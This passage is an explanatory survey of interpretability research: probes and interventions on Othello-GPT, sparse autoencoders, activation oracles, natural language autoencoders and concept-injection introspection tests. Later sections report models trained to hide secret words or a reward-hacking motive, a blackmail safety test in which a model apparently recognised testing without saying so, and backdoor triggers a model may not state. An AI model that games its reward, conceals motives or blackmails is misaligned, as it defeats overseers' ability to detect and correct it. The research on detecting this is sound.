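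The version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

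The team then looked for the board in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for a given input. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe works like the linear classifiers used on brain scans, while a nonlinear probe can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at the layer where it did best.

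| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Calling every square empty would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time, so even the untrained network's activations carry some information about the board, as expected given that they still carry traces of the moves. The nonlinear probe did far better on the trained networks, which suggests that training added something. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself work out the board. The untrained network only partly checks for this, because it may preserve the moves in a form that is harder for a probe to use.

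### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues therefore intervened by changing the activations to see what happened to the predictions. A simple position illustrates the idea. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at D6, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White can now reply at C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal because it would trap the black disc on D5 between C6 and white's disc on E4.

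Suppose we alter the activations until the probe classifies D5 as white. If the network uses this information to predict moves, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting D3, D7 and F5, which would be legal on the altered board. No legal game could reach that board after one move, because black's first move always captures a disc. A network that had only memorised which replies follow D6 would have no basis for the new predictions.

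Li and colleagues tested 2,000 edits of this kind, half of which produced boards that legal play could not reach. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the network's predictions and for each illegal move included. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. When they left the activations unedited and compared the predictions with the altered boards, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59.

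The researchers had to make each edit at several layers. In one example, the next layer changed the edited disc back, and the edit lasted only after they had repeated it in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) infers that someone may be able to read the board from one layer but need to alter several to control it, because the layers build up the board gradually and use it as they go.

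### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on how Li and colleagues had labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. The next table shows both sets of labels for the position above, before and after white replies at C6 and turns D5 white.

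| Square | Colour after D6 | Label, white to move | Colour after C6 | Label, black to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | empty | empty | white | theirs |
| D4 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| D5 | black | theirs | white | theirs |
| D6 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| E4 | white | mine | white | theirs |
| E5 | black | theirs | black | mine |

The player to move has changed, so the disc on D4 has a new label even though its colour is the same. The disc on D5 has changed colour as well, so it keeps the label "theirs".

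A linear probe can find one set of labels and miss the other because it can add values but cannot multiply them together. For an occupied square, let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose an activation carries *m* and *t* but not their product. A linear probe for colour can then compute only a sum such as *am* + *bt* + *d*, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal, so *a* + *b* + *d* and −*a* − *b* + *d* must both be positive, and adding them shows that *d* is positive. The disc is white when *m* and *t* differ, so *a* − *b* + *d* and −*a* + *b* + *d* must both be negative, and adding them shows that *d* is negative. No choice of weights satisfies both requirements.

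With the new labels, a linear probe correctly classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with about 75 per cent with the black and white labels. Nanda and colleagues could also change the encoded board by adding a multiple of a single vector at each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more elaborate edits.

The investigators had relabelled the discs without changing the network. People who watch Othello think of the discs as black and white, and those labels made the network's code look complicated. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why "mine" and "theirs" suit this network better. The network predicts moves for both players, and to tell whether a move is legal, it only needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

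The choice between these labels is less arbitrary than the choice of which voltage to call 1 in the gate that computes either AND or OR. Nanda and colleagues found that some components that bring in information from earlier moves draw on only one player's moves, which is independent evidence that the network separates the two players by turn. But both sets of labels describe the same boards, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. The result is therefore better evidence of how the network encodes the board than of whether it encodes one. It also shows that failing to find something with a simple probe is weak evidence that it is absent.

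### What a successful probe leaves open

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned to do the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks. They assigned each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a language network's activations. The network could not have learned these labels, so the probe's accuracy on them measures its ability to memorise. A probe's success is good evidence about the network only if the probe does much better on the real property than on the arbitrary labels.

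A probe may also succeed because the answer is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares Othello probes with predictions based on which player placed each disc, ignoring all later captures. For black and white, those predictions are right about 80 per cent of the time and the linear probe only 74 per cent, so the probe's success need not reflect any tracking of captures. For "mine" and "theirs", the predictions are right 81 per cent of the time and the probe 99 per cent. In this case, the activations contain easily accessible information that someone could get from the moves only by working out the captures.

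Even then, the network might not use the information. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on language tasks can encode properties that their tasks do not require. Critics of brain decoding make the same point about signals in the visual cortex. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes for Othello that distinguish legal from illegal moves, and one kind of illegal move from another. Since both the board and the legality of moves can be decoded from the activations, decoding alone cannot show which the network relies on.

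An intervention can show that a pattern makes a specific difference to the network's output, as when editing D5 alters exactly the predictions that depend on D5. But an edit can also push the network into a state that never normally occurs, so a successful edit does not prove that the network usually reaches its predictions in the same way. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that it does not always do so. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty, the network may have a simpler way of finding legal moves. Edits to the board still changed its predictions at that stage, with an average of 0.112 errors, so it seems to use the board as well.

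### A board built from local rules

The network cannot update a picture of the board after each move, as a person following a game would, because it has only eight layers for successive steps and a game can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, proposes that the network combines many rules, each applying to a small part of the board. One such rule concerns four neighbouring squares in a column. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as theirs. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when the disc on B4 was already "mine", and later layers then correct the error.

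Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a short decision tree to each artificial neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity from a few features of the board. The trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The team then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8 per cent where a different pattern did.

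So the rules matter, but the network often predicted the move without them, and more than half of the neurons in that layer did not fit a short rule. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* adds what it calls mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules, though it tested only one set of rules.

Many of these rules work out who owns a square, and the probes read their combined results. A network can represent the board using many such local rules, without a general one. The local rules matter more for how far we should expect the board to remain accurate, since rules that are usually right can fail in unusual positions.

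How well a network tracks the board also depends on its training. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Keyon Vafa and others, which found that the version trained on championship games sometimes predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. That version also produces mostly invalid games if someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games does not have this problem.

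Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test. They gave boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and tested how the networks labelled new games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The Othello networks did this only weakly, and their labels tended to depend on which moves were legal next. This is evidence against the idea that the network generally organises games by their boards. It is weaker evidence that the original network does not represent the board, because what a network learns most easily from new examples may differ from what it used before.

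Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, offer more support for the claim that such networks represent the board. They trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the board's layout and developed similar features for it. This makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of one network's design. But a network can encode the layout without relying on it in every new task, so the result is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' findings.

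### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Geiger and his colleagues have developed causal abstraction, a more exact way to test a claim about what a network computes. The researcher first writes a simple causal model. For Othello, it might have a variable for the owner of each square and a rule that calculates the legal moves from those variables. She then proposes a mapping from parts of the network's activations to the variables. The mapping holds if changing those activations and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the causal model.

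Researchers often test this by swapping parts of activations between two inputs. Suppose D5 is "theirs" in one game and "mine" in another. The researcher takes the part of the second game's activation that she has matched with D5 and copies it into the first game's activation. She also sets D5 to "mine" in the simple model of the first game and calculates which moves are then legal. If the network's predictions agree with the simple model's results over many such swaps, she has good evidence that the network and the model work in the same way at that level of detail.

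The strength of the evidence depends on which mappings she allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained complicated mappings for language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some of the mappings still matched these models perfectly to an algorithm that can. Similarly, someone who pairs the characters of a Chinese book with English words until it reads as *Cinderella* is supplying the story themselves.

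One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Nanda and colleagues' edits are more convincing than the earlier ones partly because they add a fixed vector, which leaves the investigator little room to supply computation that the network doesn't perform. But restricting mappings to linear ones needs justification, because it assumes that networks encode what they use in a linear form. A researcher who applied this restriction to the labels "black" and "white" would have concluded that Othello-GPT did not encode the board. Testing a mapping on games that weren't used to choose it also helps, though it does not show that a different mapping would fail.

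### Board or move list

If a simple mapping passed all these tests, we would know that a pattern in the network varies with who owns D5 and that the network uses this pattern to predict moves. This would not settle whether the pattern is about a square on a board.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that he takes to be jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

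- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
- The state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The conditions rule out many facts that merely correlate with a state. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody's behaviour when navigating by the map relates to that ink, so the map does not represent it. Unlike Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to success, since someone who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost but is still using a map.

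Othello-GPT meets these conditions fairly well. Probes show that its internal states carry information about the board, and editing these states shows that the network can use this information and that the states help produce its predictions. It also predicts legal moves in games that were not in its training data.

However, the state meets the conditions equally well on a rival reading. Let *F* be the property that a list of moves has when applying the rules of Othello to it puts an opponent's disc on D5. In legal games, D5 is "theirs" exactly when the list has *F*, so a state that carries information about one carries the same amount about the other. Yetman measures this information by how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the state, which is equal in the two cases. The network's behaviour and mechanism are also the same on both readings. We can therefore say that the state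 represents either a disc on a board or a fact about a list of symbols. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent only text or the wider world, and his four conditions do not settle the question here.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) favours the view that the network represents the board. It describes a crow that has heard people call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. Beside the crow is a grid made of two kinds of seeds that shows the current position. It would be natural to conclude that the crow keeps track of the board, but part of the example's force comes from how the seeds look. We recognise a board in them because we have seen one, whereas an activation is a list of numbers that we need a key to interpret.

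The edits that produced unreachable boards seem to offer a better argument, because no legal list of moves corresponds to the edited state. If the state described the list as a whole, it is hard to see what it would describe after the edit. A defender of the rival reading can answer that the state combines separate descriptions of the list, one for each square, which cannot all be true after the edit. They would still be about the list, just as a map that shows three towns at impossible distances from one another is still about towns.

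The key that links the network's states to a board comes from outside the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this explicit by including the convention that assigns each symbol to a square among its "bridge principles". We could use the same symbols for a game played with cards in 64 numbered envelopes, if its rules had the same structure. The same lists of symbols would be legal, and a network trained on them in the same way would be identical. The experiments therefore support the claim that the network encodes something with the structure of an Othello board, but not the claim that it represents discs rather than cards.

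An externalist could look to the network's history, as Cappelen and Dever do with SmartCredit. The championship version learned from records of games that people had played, so its states have a causal connection to real boards. The other version learned from games that a program generated at random, with no real board involved. On this view, there is a stronger case that the championship version represents boards, although it tracks them less accurately. On Egan's view, we could describe either version as representing a board when explaining how it finds legal moves, and leave the board out when explaining how it continues a list of symbols.

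### From a feature to an attitude

In *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. Each attitude involves a proposition, which can be true or false, and a relation to it, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. Finding a network's active features does not by itself identify the proposition or the relation. Features for frogs and for greenness could be active together without the network representing that any frog is green, just as the two ideas in Rorty's example do not amount to a judgement.

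The Othello probes get further than this, because each one combines a particular square with a status and so could find the proposition that D5 holds an opponent's disc. The edits are also some evidence about the attitude. When researchers change what the network encodes about D5, its predictions change as they would if D5 had really changed, and a belief about D5 would affect a player's choice of move in roughly the same way.

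The resemblance to belief is limited, however. A player who believes that D5 is white can also say so, bet on it or wonder whether she has misremembered. The same belief would lead her to one move if she wanted to win and another if she wanted to lose. Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves, so its encoding of the board affects almost nothing else. If having a belief requires having many related ones, Dennett's objection to inserting a belief about a brother in Cleveland applies here too. Someone who accepts a less demanding notion of belief can say that the network has simple beliefs about the board, but the experiments do not show which notion to adopt.

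Chalmers describes a more ambitious goal, thought logging, which would record all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. A probe is poorly suited to this because its designer must choose the proposition in advance. The researchers who studied Othello-GPT could list every possible state of every square, but the first team still chose labels that hid the simplest form of the code. Nobody could write such a list for a language model that can discuss almost anything, so a thought logger would need some way to find propositions that its designers had not thought to look for.

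## Language-model activations put into words

Unlike probes, several methods can suggest contents for a language model's activations without researchers specifying the candidates in advance. Researchers can split an activation into parts and then label them, train a language model to describe the activation in English, or ask the original model what is going on inside it.

### Features and their labels

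A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Individual numbers in an activation are hard to label because one number may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than its activations have numbers, so the features have to overlap.

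A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate the features combined in an activation. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction for each feature, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rebuilds the activation (apart from a constant) as *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … In one common version, training minimises the squared difference between *h* and the rebuilt activation, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty favours rebuilding each activation from only a few features.

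This training does not name the features. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most, writes down what they have in common, and checks how well this label predicts the feature's response to new passages. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this check by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature detects. In the same way, testers who used only pond scenes would label the frog's convexity detector "bug".

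In a 2025 paper, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automatic labelling procedure scored the resulting features about as well as features from trained models. Even a random network produces different activations for "dog" and "Thursday", much as the untrained Othello network preserved traces of the moves, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds mainly to one kind of text. A good label therefore shows what activates a feature, but not that the network learned to represent that thing or uses the feature.

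Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only their random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, runs shared only 30 per cent of them. One run might have a single feature for dogs where another has separate features for terriers and spaniels, and the labels could be accurate in both. But apparently no single list of features will appear in every run, so an inspector who finds no feature for deception in one run cannot conclude that the model does not represent deception.

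Intervening on a feature gives better evidence of what it represents than its label does. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, they found a feature labelled "Texas" that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

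Many features with good labels matter less to the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a clear example, though from only one small model and one task. It studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink, and found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing these features lowered the score of the matching name, but even with fifteen removed at once, the model was still right on 98 per cent of the test sentences. More selective features tended to have less effect.

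### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train the oracle from a copy of the target. They record the target's activations while it reads some text, then give the oracle a prompt containing placeholders and a question, such as whether the text is positive. They rescale the recorded activations so that they are neither too large nor too small, and add them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders in an early layer.

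The team trained each oracle on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about the text, and requests for the tokens just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the text. The oracle thus learned to match activations to content using evidence from outside the activations, as the brain decoders did when researchers knew which story was playing.

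The team then tested the oracle on information that was not in the text. In one test, researchers had trained target models to help users guess a secret word, such as "tree", without stating it. The oracle's answer was correct 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word had not appeared in the target's input or output, so the oracle was not simply recovering the prompt. The oracle also outperformed the earlier internal methods on two other tests with hidden information, although in one of the three tests a method that used only the target's ordinary outputs outperformed the oracle.

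An oracle that is right only some of the time is more useful if there is a way to tell when it is right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words, and the oracles were right on 17 to 65 per cent of samples. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100 per cent confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times was more informative, because the answers agreed 75 per cent of the time in the sample it got right and only 10 per cent in the other.

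The oracles did best when the researchers listed twenty possible words and scored each one. This more than doubled accuracy for some oracles, so the activations evidently supported better answers than the oracles gave when they wrote freely. But an inspector using this method has to supply the possible answers, as someone designing a probe does.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The question can also bias an oracle's answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle may say yes because the question makes Russian seem likely. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) by asking no question about the activation's particular content.

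A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the description the verbalizer wrote for it, and *R*(*z*) is what the reconstructor made of that description. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more closely.

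The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the average squared error by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula contains no reward for truth, or even for readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which they asked another Claude model to read passages of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. During the main training, they penalized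 the verbalizer for drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

The researchers used the descriptions to form hypotheses that they could check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer started. The researchers suspected that some training examples had paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and then found such examples. In another case, a calculating tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this.

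They also tested whether the descriptions could help uncover a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder could find the reason for the odd behaviour without seeing the model's training data. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The descriptions' usefulness depended on the layer, since those from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system.

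### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text that produced the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details.

The rates are worse for the smaller models whose autoencoders Anthropic has released. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one example, a passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The description was right that the passage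 was about somebody's real name, and two of the invented surnames end in "-ell", as the true one does.

Such descriptions can still be informative. When Lek and colleagues gave another language model only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, it chose the right one at least 96 per cent of the time. A reader can learn the topic and the kind of sentence from a description even when most of its details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, which they found are more often true.

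These figures measure how well the descriptions match the text, which is not quite the same as how well they match the activation. If a model misreads a passage about a nurse and represents her as a doctor, an accurate description of the activation will mention a doctor, and a judge who compares it with the passage will count this as an error. Such misrepresentation in the target model could account for some of the false claims, but it seems very unlikely to account for three different real names in one description.

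Rebuilding the activations more accurately does not reliably make the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilt activations improved.

### Four descriptions, swapped

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation accurately from a false description, as an invented example shows. A model reads four texts, each about only one thing (dogs, fractions, rain or violins), and each text produces an activation of two numbers. The verbalizer gives each text a description that belongs to another. The table shows the results when the reconstructor interprets the descriptions as an English speaker would, and when it has learned the same swap.

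| Text is about | Activation | Description | Rebuilt from ordinary English | Rebuilt after learning the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | "about fractions" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| fractions | (0, 1) | "about rain" | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| rain | (−1, 0) | "about violins" | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| violins | (0, −1) | "about dogs" | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The mean of the four activations is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor reads the descriptions as ordinary English, every squared error is 2. For dogs, for example, it is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)². The score is 1 − 2/1 = −1, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Once the reconstructor has learned the swap, every error is 0 and the score is 1, although every description is false.

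The four descriptions can be assigned to the four texts in 24 ways, and a reconstructor that has learned the assignment can score 1 with any of them. Only one assignment makes all the descriptions true, and nine make all of them false. The training objective gives no basis for choosing among the 24, just as the gate's voltages gave no basis for deciding whether it computed AND or OR.

Lek and colleagues describe a related problem, also involving four activations pointing in opposite directions, in which a true but incomplete description may earn no reward. Suppose the verbalizer writes "about dogs or rain" for both the dog text and the rain text. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the remaining activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have the same mean as all four, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. Their alternative method rewards a description for helping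 to remove random noise from a copy of the activation. If the noisy copy leaves it unclear whether the text was about dogs or fractions, the description can rule out fractions. In their tests, this method kept most of the descriptions' usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

Several things make a wholesale swap unlikely in practice. The warm start teaches both parts roughly the right use of the words. If the verbalizer then began calling dogs fractions while the reconstructor still used ordinary English, the error would rise. The penalty on drifting also discourages such a change. Both parts are copies of a model already trained on English, so a description that mentions dogs should help the reconstructor produce something like the activation for a text about dogs. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the descriptions degenerate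 into garbled text while the score kept rising.

The team also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, which is evidence against a code that depends on the exact wording. These changes would not reveal the swap in the table, because "about fractions" in French would still lead the reconstructor to the activation for dogs. Comparing the descriptions with the texts is a better test, and the fairly high rate of true claims about themes rules out a complete swap for Opus 4.6.

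Zhang and Turner came closer to producing one. They trained an autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the usual method, except that they asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. After the main training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as an autoencoder that had started from ordinary summaries, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.70. But the main training did very little to make its claims true. Only 0.7 per cent were true of the text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the other autoencoder.

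However, the false summaries were partly true. Claude usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a description's final paragraph, which concerns that word, matters most for rebuilding the activation. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on that paragraph alone, it scored 0.67. A little true information may therefore account for most of the reconstruction.

In another experiment, every summary included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information, whereas a false sentence that varies with the activation can help with reconstruction.

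### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that a state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second could be deleted, or replaced with a false account of what the state does, without making the reconstruction any worse.

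They accept that words about what a state does can affect the rebuilt activation. But they argue that training rewards such words for moving it closer to the original, whether or not the words are true. They also note that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims to see which mattered for rebuilding, true claims mattered more than false ones, but all the claims were about the text. Nobody had tested claims about what the model was doing.

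The strongest evidence on the other side comes from editing the descriptions. Given the first line of a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

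The researchers tested a second edit on a model whose instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. When a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation, without naming the output they wanted, and changed the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers more often than before the edit, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The researchers warn that the behaviour was brittle and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

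A swapped code would fail this sort of test. In the example with four texts, editing "about fractions" to "about rain" would push the model from dogs towards fractions, and anyone expecting it to write about rain would notice. The edits are therefore good evidence that at least some of the words in the descriptions have their ordinary meanings. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering tested the descriptions, and that the rebuilding score would have been the same for a false description of the same state. They seem right about the score, but the descriptions are still in a better position than their paper's title suggests, because anyone can test a claim in the same way, as they themselves recommend.

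Their standard also requires a description to give more than the content of a state. In one of their examples, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Either could satisfy someone who wants to know what the activation represents. The complaint is therefore most serious when people use a description to explain why a model acted as it did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, encourages this use by saying that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

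Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' hardest case concerns models that may recognise they are being tested. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and researchers check whether it will blackmail the engineer. In their example, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations presented the scenario as constructed. Across 16 sets of test questions, the descriptions suggested awareness of testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 sets, and in 7 of those sets the model never mentioned being tested. Making the questions more realistic tended to make such descriptions less common, as did steering the model away from a pattern associated with being tested.

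Šekrst and Geld answer that these checks show only that some state varies with whether the model is being tested. A state that represented artificial wording, or the format of an exam question, would vary in the same way. The frog presents the same problem, since flies and small dark moving things also occur together. Further experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities, for instance by giving real users' questions the format of an exam, but they could not by themselves settle whether what remained was a belief.

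If a description doesn't mention something, that is also only weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. In the full set of blackmail transcripts, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the researchers had described only fifty tokens from each long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that this method cannot put some contents into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently, may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it. They call this concern speculative, but it matters for anyone who would treat descriptions that show nothing suspicious as proof that a model is hiding nothing.

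### Injecting a concept and asking about it

One could also ask the target model itself. But language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can produce convincing reports whatever is happening inside them. To address this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, puts a known state into the model and checks whether its report changes to match.

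To make a state for "all caps", for example, he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on comparable text not in capitals. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added this difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. In a successful trial, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

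Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This dependence runs inside the model, and does not come from the model reading its own earlier words.
- The model has registered something about its own state before reporting it, and is not merely turning the state into words.

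The last condition excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because someone has raised the activity that produces that word. Lindsey did not test this condition directly. The model's answers when he asked whether it noticed an injected thought give indirect evidence, since a state that merely made the model say "shouting" would not obviously make it first say that it noticed a thought.

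In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if a model had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said it had not. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model seems to have been using information about its earlier states, rather than only checking whether the word made sense. But Lindsey stresses that failures were more common than successes in this research, and that most of what a model adds about its supposed experience cannot be checked.

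### Detecting that, without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injected thought in any trial without one. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 14 per cent at any layer.

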